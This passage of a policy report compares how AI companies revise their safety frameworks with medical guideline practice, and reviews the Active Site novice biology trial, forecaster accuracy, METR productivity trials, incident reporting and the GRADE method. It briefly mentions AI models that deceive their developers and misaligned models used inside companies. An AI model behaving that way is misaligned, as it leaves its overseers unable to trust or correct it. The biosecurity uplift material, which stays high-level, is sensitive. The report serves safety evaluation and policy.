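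METR had also criticised Anthropic's first risk report, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questioned the use of survey answers, because METR had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys in its own research. It also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

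However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but now values them because Anthropic reveals alarming information that it had no duty to disclose, such as the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These steps make it easier to catch a biased judgment, but the company still makes the decision. The frameworks clearly share medicine's conflict of interest, and it is more direct than on most medical panels.

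### How the frameworks have changed

Companies revise their frameworks often enough to provide some data on how long safety measures last. The table below sorts prominent changes by three companies according to what happened to the measure and why. It is less systematic than the cardiology study that tracked 619 recommendations. "Experience" means the company had trouble carrying out the measure. "Judgment" means it changed its view without citing new data or its rivals. New measures count as strengthened.

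| Company and date | Measure | What happened | Apparent reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full testing every three months | Weakened to six months | Experience |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A sixfold margin of safety before a threshold | Dropped | Experience |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that advances AI research | Strengthened | Judgment |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Defining tests for the next safety level in advance | Dropped | Judgment |
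| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security against sophisticated insiders | Weakened | Judgment |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pausing if safeguards are inadequate | Dropped | Competition |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Security against theft by states | Weakened to an industry recommendation | Competition |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A threshold for replacing junior researchers | Dropped | Unclear |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Existing filters and security | Retained | – |
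| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports | Strengthened | Judgment |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Outside review at the request of its oversight trust | Strengthened | Unclear |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tracking the risk of mass persuasion | Dropped | Judgment |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Limits on releasing the riskiest models | Weakened if a rival releases one | Competition |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Attention to misaligned models used inside the company | Strengthened | Judgment |
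| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Tracking harmful manipulation | Strengthened | Judgment |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A section on governance | Strengthened | Unclear |

Nine of these changes weakened or dropped a measure, and six strengthened one. The balance means little because controversial changes attract more attention than routine ones. Competition was the reason for three changes, practical experience for two and a change of judgment for seven. None of the changes followed outcome data showing that a safeguard had failed to prevent harm or was unnecessary. Cardiology panels also downgraded much of their advice without new trials, but at least some of their changes followed trials.

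### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most disputed change is to the pledge to pause. Under Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the safety levels "implicitly" required the company to stop training stronger models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In 2024, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that kept risk acceptable. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed that commitment.

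The company's main reason was competition. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it feared careful developers would fall behind reckless ones, a situation that "has not yet arisen" but looked likely. It dropped a major precaution because of a forecast about its rivals, without new evidence that the precaution was useless or harmful.

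GovAI partly defends dropping the pledge. The pledge always had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the policy's second version, Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting this could trigger a pause or very expensive protections. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first, but came to think that openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one the company would not follow.

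Anthropic replaced the pledge with narrower ones. It will delay development if it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both conditions depend on knowing what rivals are doing, and Anthropic says it will often lack that information. It later clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

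Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November 2026 the company stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic did this voluntarily, less than a year after dropping its pledge to pause. A company can do more or less than its framework says it will. A written pledge still has value, because outsiders can object when a company breaks it, whereas management can end a voluntary pause at any time.

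### Changes to thresholds and risks

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to defend as a stable standard. On 10 February 2026, the company admitted that it had difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower of its two thresholds, for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only one, for a much larger acceleration of AI research. If a model had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits to giving that explanation, though its risk reports may include some of the same material.

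The company then revised the remaining definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". All of these changes could be honest attempts to measure something elusive. But a company that redefines a threshold while approaching it gives outsiders good reason to be suspicious, and they can't easily tell whether a change makes the definition more accurate or just suits the company.

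The timing of the insider rule raises the same question. Anthropic narrowed its stronger security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying it to a model. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users who got around the filters. These claims are judgments about threats rather than findings, though they may well be correct.

Changes that followed experience are more reassuring. After its first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses, including tests that were three days late and others that had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that the three-month schedule had led to rushed work, and extended it to six months. It also abandoned the sixfold margin because its tests couldn't measure one reliably. The company had set that rigorous-looking number before anyone knew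 how to apply it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached opposite conclusions about persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking the risk that a model might persuade people on a mass scale, which it said did not meet its definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle the risk through its terms of service, for example by restricting political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing because the old framework's worst case was a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

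Five months later, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind was widening the risks its framework covered to include harmful manipulation. OpenAI's separate legal framework of May 2026 also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which the European Code of Practice requires companies to assess. The two companies had access to much the same research, and when experts with similar evidence disagree this much, a framework's contents depend partly on who wrote it.

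Outsiders can also misread changes to a framework. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk" but would now release "high risk" ones with suitable protections. OpenAI used to rate models after counting the effect of safeguards, but it now rates their abilities first and then requires safeguards. Some of the apparent loosening is therefore a change in labels, although the provision for matching a rival's release does weaken the framework.

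OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the update as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. A forum analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it found almost nothing in the framework on how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and so doubted that the framework was much of a commitment.

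### Where AI frameworks have an advantage

AI companies can correct a mistake much faster than most medical panels. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, about once every four months, while the British guidelines discussed earlier went a median of 7.2 years before an update. Speed helps only if companies revise in response to evidence, since a company can remove an inconvenient rule as quickly as a useless one. Anthropic at least publishes a log of its changes, with reasons for many of them. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a log, outsiders can't easily distinguish sensible adaptation from backsliding.

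Some frameworks also state in advance what would make the company act. Anthropic's test of doubled progress is one example, and METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Cardiology panels, by contrast, scored badly on explaining how they would update their guidelines. A numerical trigger can be wrong, but unlike the word "severe", it lets outsiders argue about whether a company has reached it, as METR did in November.

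AI companies may also be able to learn more from their own failures than doctors can. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug rarely finds out what would have happened otherwise. A company that discovers an eleven-month gap in a filter may have records of what users asked during the gap and after it closed, and could compare how often they got dangerous answers in each period. This would still measure a surrogate, and users may have changed in the meantime. But it would directly test a working safeguard on real users, and the company could finish it in weeks.

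## Whether benchmarks and expert forecasts predict real outcomes

Capability evaluations are surrogate outcomes, which can mislead, as extra heartbeats did in the CAST trial. Researchers have now compared a few AI benchmarks and expert forecasts with what happened when people used the models for real work.

### A benchmark that models beat

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher at METR. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but excludes openly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results, describes the test as a measure of practical knowledge, not of whether someone could misuse biology from start to finish. Experts answered only 21.1% of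 the test's 107 text-only questions correctly, so a model can outscore them and still get most questions wrong.

Low scores on tests of expert knowledge used to be reassuring, because a model that knew less than an expert seemed unlikely to raise a novice to expert level. High scores are harder to interpret, because they don't show that a novice could ask the right questions, spot a wrong answer or do the hands-on work.

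### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, tested this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. In one group, 77 novices could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

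Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on basic tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

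| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. The result for growing cells was borderline, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. The gap among regular attenders was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons and excluded everyone who dropped out.

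The AI group did get further through the work. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

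The trial was also too small for such hard tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. To have an 80% chance, they would have needed roughly 400 people in each group, five times as many as they recruited. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help, but the trial is much better evidence that they did not turn most novices into competent virologists.

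### Why the benchmark and the trial disagreed

Novices did far better with AI on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone were often more accurate than the novices using them, so the novices did not draw on the models' full ability.

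More of AI's expected benefit was lost in the laboratory. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used AI most were no better at growing cells.

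Poor bench skills explain only some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents a reanalysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of a task in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task, which suggests that most of them failed at the bench. But laboratory notebooks showed that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, which puts the success rate among them at 41%.

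The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is plausible, but it infers results for people from tests of models, and that kind of inference failed in 2025.

The trial may also understate the risk for other reasons. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, could not work on the tasks outside the sessions, and had no specialised biology software built on top of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A determined attacker could spend longer, learn more about using the models or already have some training. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

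Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and let people attempt most tasks separately instead of completing one continuous project. It isn't clear which set of differences matters more.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions for the three core tasks with the results. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about world events.

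| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated novices' ability rather than AI's effect. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected AI to double it. Experts may forget how hard their skills were to learn. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

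When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change was reasonable because the trial could rule out little. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. By these estimates, a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, because an attacker also needs materials, motive and a way to avoid being caught.

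The forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. That may be too low, because they made the prediction before SecureBio and RAND showed how much bad advice the 2025 models had given.

### Forecasts about safeguards

An earlier study by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about safeguards as well as danger. They estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers.

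| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The last row combines several safeguards. Companies would keep their most capable models' weights private and stop users from bypassing the models' restrictions with prompts, and the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). This estimate is entirely opinion, and the study has no more direct evidence on whether AI safeguards work.

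Researchers have checked one of the study's forecasts. Most participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks models have probably also reached another listed ability, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

The forecasters in the two studies underestimated how fast models would improve on a benchmark, then overestimated how much the improved models would help people in a laboratory. A regulator couldn't correct for both errors by assuming that experts are always too relaxed or always too worried.

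The early success of o3 also tested the experts' conditional forecast, which put the risk at 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. When the institute surveyed forecasters for the Active Site trial, after o3 had done so, the median risk estimate was still 0.3%. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the comparison isn't clean. But it suggests that forecasters may not raise their estimates when a condition they set in advance is met, perhaps because a benchmark looks less alarming once a model has passed it and nothing has happened. Companies that write capability thresholds into their frameworks could also be tempted to discount a threshold once a model has crossed it.

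Nobody has tested the forecast that safeguards would cut the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, and what happens in 2028 won't show whether it is right. The probability of a year without an epidemic is 98.75% at the higher risk and 99.6% at the lower, so such a year would hardly favour one estimate over the other.

### METR's trial of software developers

A software trial produced a similar surprise, and there is more follow-up evidence for it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Between February and June 2025, the developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

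| Source | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The experts were wrong about the direction of the effect, and so were the developers, even after doing the work. Benchmarks and several earlier studies had also suggested that AI sped up programming, but many of the studies used small artificial tasks or counted lines of code. Becker and colleagues stressed that the result applied to experienced people working on large, familiar projects with early-2025 tools, and that later models might well speed up the same people.

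That probably happened within a year. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

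If developers withhold tasks on which AI helps, an experiment can greatly understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but does nothing for the rest. AI then saves 25 of 100 hours, or 25%. If the developer withholds 40 of the tasks on which AI helps, the experiment includes only 60 tasks, and AI saves five of 60 hours, or about 8%. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

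Routine medical treatments are hard to test for the same reason, but in software the problem arose within months. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much AI now helped.

### Weaker measures of the same effect

In a later survey that METR (2026) published in May, people said AI had multiplied the value of their technical work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

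One can also start from how much code people write. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree, used a standard economic model to convert this into research output. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, output would rise by a factor of

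8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

But AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. The first METR trial suggested that it did, though how many more was very uncertain. If we assume the central estimate of 1.83 times as many lines, and that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's figure falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Whether Anthropic's researchers have doubled their output therefore depends on how many extra lines we assume AI uses.

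Anthropic's threshold concerns the company's overall rate of progress, which also depends on computing power. METR estimated, partly from benchmarks, that this rate had roughly doubled. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

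A newer experiment did not ask anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, and it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But if changing the model can nearly double people's speed, a trial of the older model is weak evidence of what people can do with the newer one.

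The Active Site trial has become outdated in the same way. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, even the newest model in the trial was six months old, and participants had been able to use it only during the trial's last few days. Both trials are still good evidence about 2025, but they have gone out of date far faster than the early beta-blocker trials did.

### A regular programme of trials

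The METR researcher, who helped run the Active Site trial, proposes repeating such trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks track what people can do. Companies would still test each new model on benchmarks, since they usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four frontier models came out during the Active Site trial.

One trial cannot establish that a benchmark predicts real outcomes. To validate a surrogate in medicine, researchers compare many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the real outcome more. Active Site's result is one data point for such a comparison. If novices' success rises with benchmark scores in later trials, companies will have some reason to trust the scores between trials. If it doesn't rise as scores do, the benchmark is a poor basis for a capability threshold.

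The first trial cost $1.9 million. That is not unusually expensive, since two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million, which AI companies could share. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing an extra model adds little. Finding people to do the work is harder than finding the money, since the first trial took four people more than a year.

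The proposal assumes that a company can correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a released model is more dangerous than its benchmarks suggested, the company can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Even for hosted models, the public would bear the extra risk for months. Safeguards also take a long time to build, so a company that starts only after an alarming trial will be late.

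The trials would also need to change. The first one covered only novices following established methods. Expert teams trying to design something new are harder to recruit, and their success is harder to define. If success rates stay low, researchers will need hundreds more participants or a more sensitive measure. Counting intermediate steps is more sensitive, but getting further through a task is itself a surrogate for finishing it.

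Better benchmarks could narrow the gap in the meantime. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine laboratory tasks that use raw experimental data. The company made them because existing tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous results that scientists deal with every day. The benchmark should test models more realistically, but it doesn't measure what a novice can do with a model's help.

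### What incident reports can add

A trial measures what people can do with AI under supervision. Incident reports record what went wrong outside a trial, so they are the closest thing AI safety has to outcome data. They can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, OpenAI's September incident showed how slowly staff could respond to a monitor's alarm.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office must produce anonymised annual summaries from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. Both sets of reports go to officials,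 so outsiders still depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose and what journalists find out.

The California definition covers only deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A filter that stops working for eleven months without anyone getting hurt would probably not count, although aviation engineers would want to study that kind of near miss.

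Counting reports can also reward the wrong company. If one company has ten incidents and detects nine, while another has 30 and detects six, the safer company will report more. It may also report more simply because more people use its models. Airlines adjust for usage by dividing accidents by flights or hours flown, and AI regulators could similarly ask how many requests a model handled or how long its agents ran. To account for differences in detection, regulators would need to know how good each company's monitoring is, which they could test by having outsiders stage incidents and seeing how many the company catches.

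## How GRADE rates certainty, and how well its ratings predict change

Someone writing an AI safety standard might have one small trial, some benchmark scores, a survey of forecasters and a few incident reports. Medical panels often have evidence just as mixed, and they most often use GRADE to decide how much to trust it and how strong their recommendations should be.

The GRADE Working Group formed in 2000. By 2020 it had more than 600 members, and over 110 organisations used its method, according to *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, 2020). The guidance had also spread across many papers, some of them out of date, as Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University and colleagues acknowledge in *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025). That year they published a simpler version, Core GRADE, as a series in the *BMJ*.

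### Questions, outcomes and starting levels

A panel first names a population, an intervention, a comparison and the outcomes (*Core GRADE 1*, Guyatt et al., 2025). It then sorts the outcomes by importance. Death is usually critical to a decision, while a few days of nausea may be important but not critical. A change in a blood test may not matter unless it predicts something patients would notice.

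The panel rates certainty separately for each outcome, because the same study can be more reliable for some outcomes than others. Patients who know they got the new drug may report less pain because they expect it to help, but this expectation can't affect whether a researcher records their death. The overall rating is normally the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. Two panels can therefore give the same studies different overall ratings if only one considers, say, long-term side effects critical.

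Evidence from randomised trials then starts at high certainty, and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 4*). The other studies start lower because of the problem that misled doctors about hormone therapy, which healthier women had tended to choose.

GRADE almost always rates evidence from studies with no comparison group as very low certainty, but it makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. One study followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy. Within 30 days, hospitals admitted 1.64 per 1,000 with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Both are rare in any given month among people who haven't had the procedure, so Guyatt and colleagues consider these figures as reliable as those from a rigorous trial.

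After adjusting the starting level, the panel assigns one of four ratings. The definitions below paraphrase *Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations Using Systematic Reviews*, and the wording in the last column follows *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Certainty | How close the true effect is to the estimate | How to describe the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
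| High | Very probably close | The treatment reduces deaths |
| Moderate | Probably close, but possibly very different | The treatment likely reduces deaths |
| Low | Possibly very different | The treatment may reduce deaths |
| Very low | Probably very different | We are very uncertain whether the treatment reduces deaths |

### Reasons to lower or raise a rating

GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* lists five reasons to lower a rating and three to raise it.

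| Factor | What the panel looks for | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies | Down |
| Inconsistency | Different results that nobody can explain | Down |
| Indirectness | Patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes that don't match the panel's question | Down |
| Imprecision | A range of plausible effects wide enough to change the conclusion | Down |
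| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable results never appeared, such as a set of small studies paid for by industry | Down |
| Large effect | An effect too big for bias to explain easily | Up |
| Dose-response | Larger effects in people who got more of the treatment | Up |
| Opposing bias | Remaining biases that would have hidden the effect, not created it | Up |

Each problem can lower the rating by one or two levels. The reasons for raising it apply mainly to studies without randomisation. Parachutes are an extreme example of a large effect, so GRADE doesn't require a trial of them. As an example of opposing bias, suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still live longer than the others. Their worse health should have made the drug look less effective, so the apparent benefit is more convincing.

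To judge risk of bias, the panel sorts the studies into low and high risk. If the high-risk studies dominate the result, the panel usually lowers the rating. If the low-risk studies provide plenty of evidence and point to a different answer, the panel uses only those studies.

Reviewers have no agreed number of flaws that makes a study high-risk. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that required a single flaw, another that required two out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and a higher one questionable. On how often such flaws distort a result, they write, "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know."

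Indirectness covers several of the failures that led to medical reversals, including changed conditions and misleading surrogates. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes COVID-19 antibody drugs that reduced deaths in randomised trials in 2020 and 2021. The virus then mutated, and laboratory tests showed that the drugs had become much worse at neutralising it. Although nobody had found a fault in the original trials, a World Health Organization panel decided that they were now only very indirect evidence, and strongly recommended against the drugs.

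For a surrogate outcome, the panel lowers the rating by one or two levels, depending on how likely a change in the surrogate is to bring a change in the outcome that matters. In people with kidney failure, for example, calcium and phosphate levels in the blood are a poor guide to whether a drug will prevent fractures, so the panel lowers the rating by two levels. Bone density is a better guide, so the panel may lower it by only one. By this rule, a trial showing that a drug suppressed extra heartbeats after a heart attack would have been, at best, moderate certainty evidence that the drug saved lives.

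By contrast, a difference in patients' age or other illnesses usually does not lower the certainty rating, because the relative effects of treatments rarely vary much between such groups.

### A worked example with steroids for pneumonia

*Core GRADE 2* uses a review of randomised trials in which people with pneumonia received either steroids, which reduce inflammation, or no steroids. Steroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. Assuming for simplicity that the trials had no other problems, only imprecision could lower the rating from its starting level of high.

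The panel has to decide whether to rate its certainty that steroids prevent any deaths or its certainty that they prevent enough deaths to matter. For the second, it sets a minimal important difference, which is the smallest effect that patients would consider worthwhile, and checks whether the confidence interval crosses it.

| What the panel asks | Does the interval (6 to 52) cross the threshold? | Certainty |
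| --- | --- | --- |
| Do steroids prevent any deaths? | No | High |
| Do they prevent at least 5 deaths per 1,000? | No | High |
| Do they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000? | Yes | Moderate |

A panel can therefore rate the evidence from the same trials as high or moderate certainty, depending on how small a benefit it thinks is worth having. A reader who sees only "moderate" might wrongly conclude that the panel doubted whether steroids work.

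The rating also depends on how ill the patients are. The panel calculates the number of deaths prevented by applying the relative effect from the trials to the risk of death without treatment. In patients with half that risk, the same relative effect would prevent about 15 deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 3 to 26. That interval crosses even the threshold of 5, so the rating for an important benefit would fall to moderate under either threshold.

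If an interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, the panel should lower the rating by two levels. A review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. If the threshold for an important effect is 10 deaths per 1,000, the evidence of an important benefit is low certainty even before the panel considers any other flaw.

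Narrow intervals can also be misleading, because trials that find very large effects often fail to replicate. When the relative benefit exceeds about 30% to 40%, the panel checks whether the studies together included as many people as a single well-planned trial would need. For an outcome that affects 10% of untreated people, such a trial could need about 6,400 people to detect a fall to 8%. If the studies included fewer, the panel lowers the rating even though the interval looks conclusive.

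### How a panel reaches a recommendation

A strong recommendation means that nearly everyone who understood the evidence would want the treatment. A conditional recommendation ("weak" in older papers) means that sensible people could choose differently, so a doctor should help each patient decide. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt et al., 2025) lists three main considerations for a recommendation: the balance of benefits, harms and burdens; the certainty of the evidence; and how much people value each outcome. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness matter most when a panel advises a whole health system.

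The panel would weigh 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients against the side effects of steroids. The pneumonia trials might be too small to measure rare side effects well, but drugs tend to have similar side effects whatever illness they treat. *Core GRADE 5* describes researchers who pooled trials of steroids in pneumonia, sepsis and severe lung injury to estimate harms more precisely. If the harms proved mild, the panel would probably make a strong recommendation, since steroids are cheap and almost everyone wants to avoid dying of pneumonia. For patients at low risk of death, the same harms might be enough to make the recommendation conditional.

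Values can be put into numbers. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, describe a panel on blood-thinning drugs which assumed that preventing one stroke was worth causing three serious stomach or bowel bleeds. They also cite a survey in which most people at risk of an irregular heartbeat would accept a 22% risk of serious bleeding to reduce their risk of stroke by 8%, but a few would accept only a small risk of bleeding. When people differ this much, a strong recommendation suits only patients whose risk of stroke is high enough to make treatment worthwhile despite the disagreement.

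Costs also vary between countries. A year's supply of an expensive drug might cost as much as employing one nurse in the United States, four in Poland or twenty in China, so panels in those countries could reasonably give different advice based on the same trials.

Andrews and colleagues apply GRADE to hormone therapy as it stood in the 1990s. Observational studies suggested that hormones greatly reduced heart disease, and equally low-quality evidence suggested that they increased breast cancer. Panels nevertheless gave advice that doctors took as a strong recommendation. Under GRADE, the panels should have made only a weak recommendation for hormones, or perhaps even against them. Women willing to take a chance could still have tried hormones, but doctors would have had less reason to urge them on everyone. Applying GRADE would not have shown that the belief about heart disease was false,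 only that the evidence was too weak for such firm advice.

### Expert opinion and modelled evidence

American and European heart societies put expert opinion in their lowest level of evidence. GRADE has no such level, because it treats opinion as an interpretation of evidence. If a surgeon recommends an operation after watching twenty patients recover, the twenty recoveries are evidence, though of very low certainty because there is no comparison group. The recommendation is the surgeon's interpretation of those recoveries, which another surgeon might not share. As Yao and colleagues point out, panels need to interpret evidence even when it is excellent.

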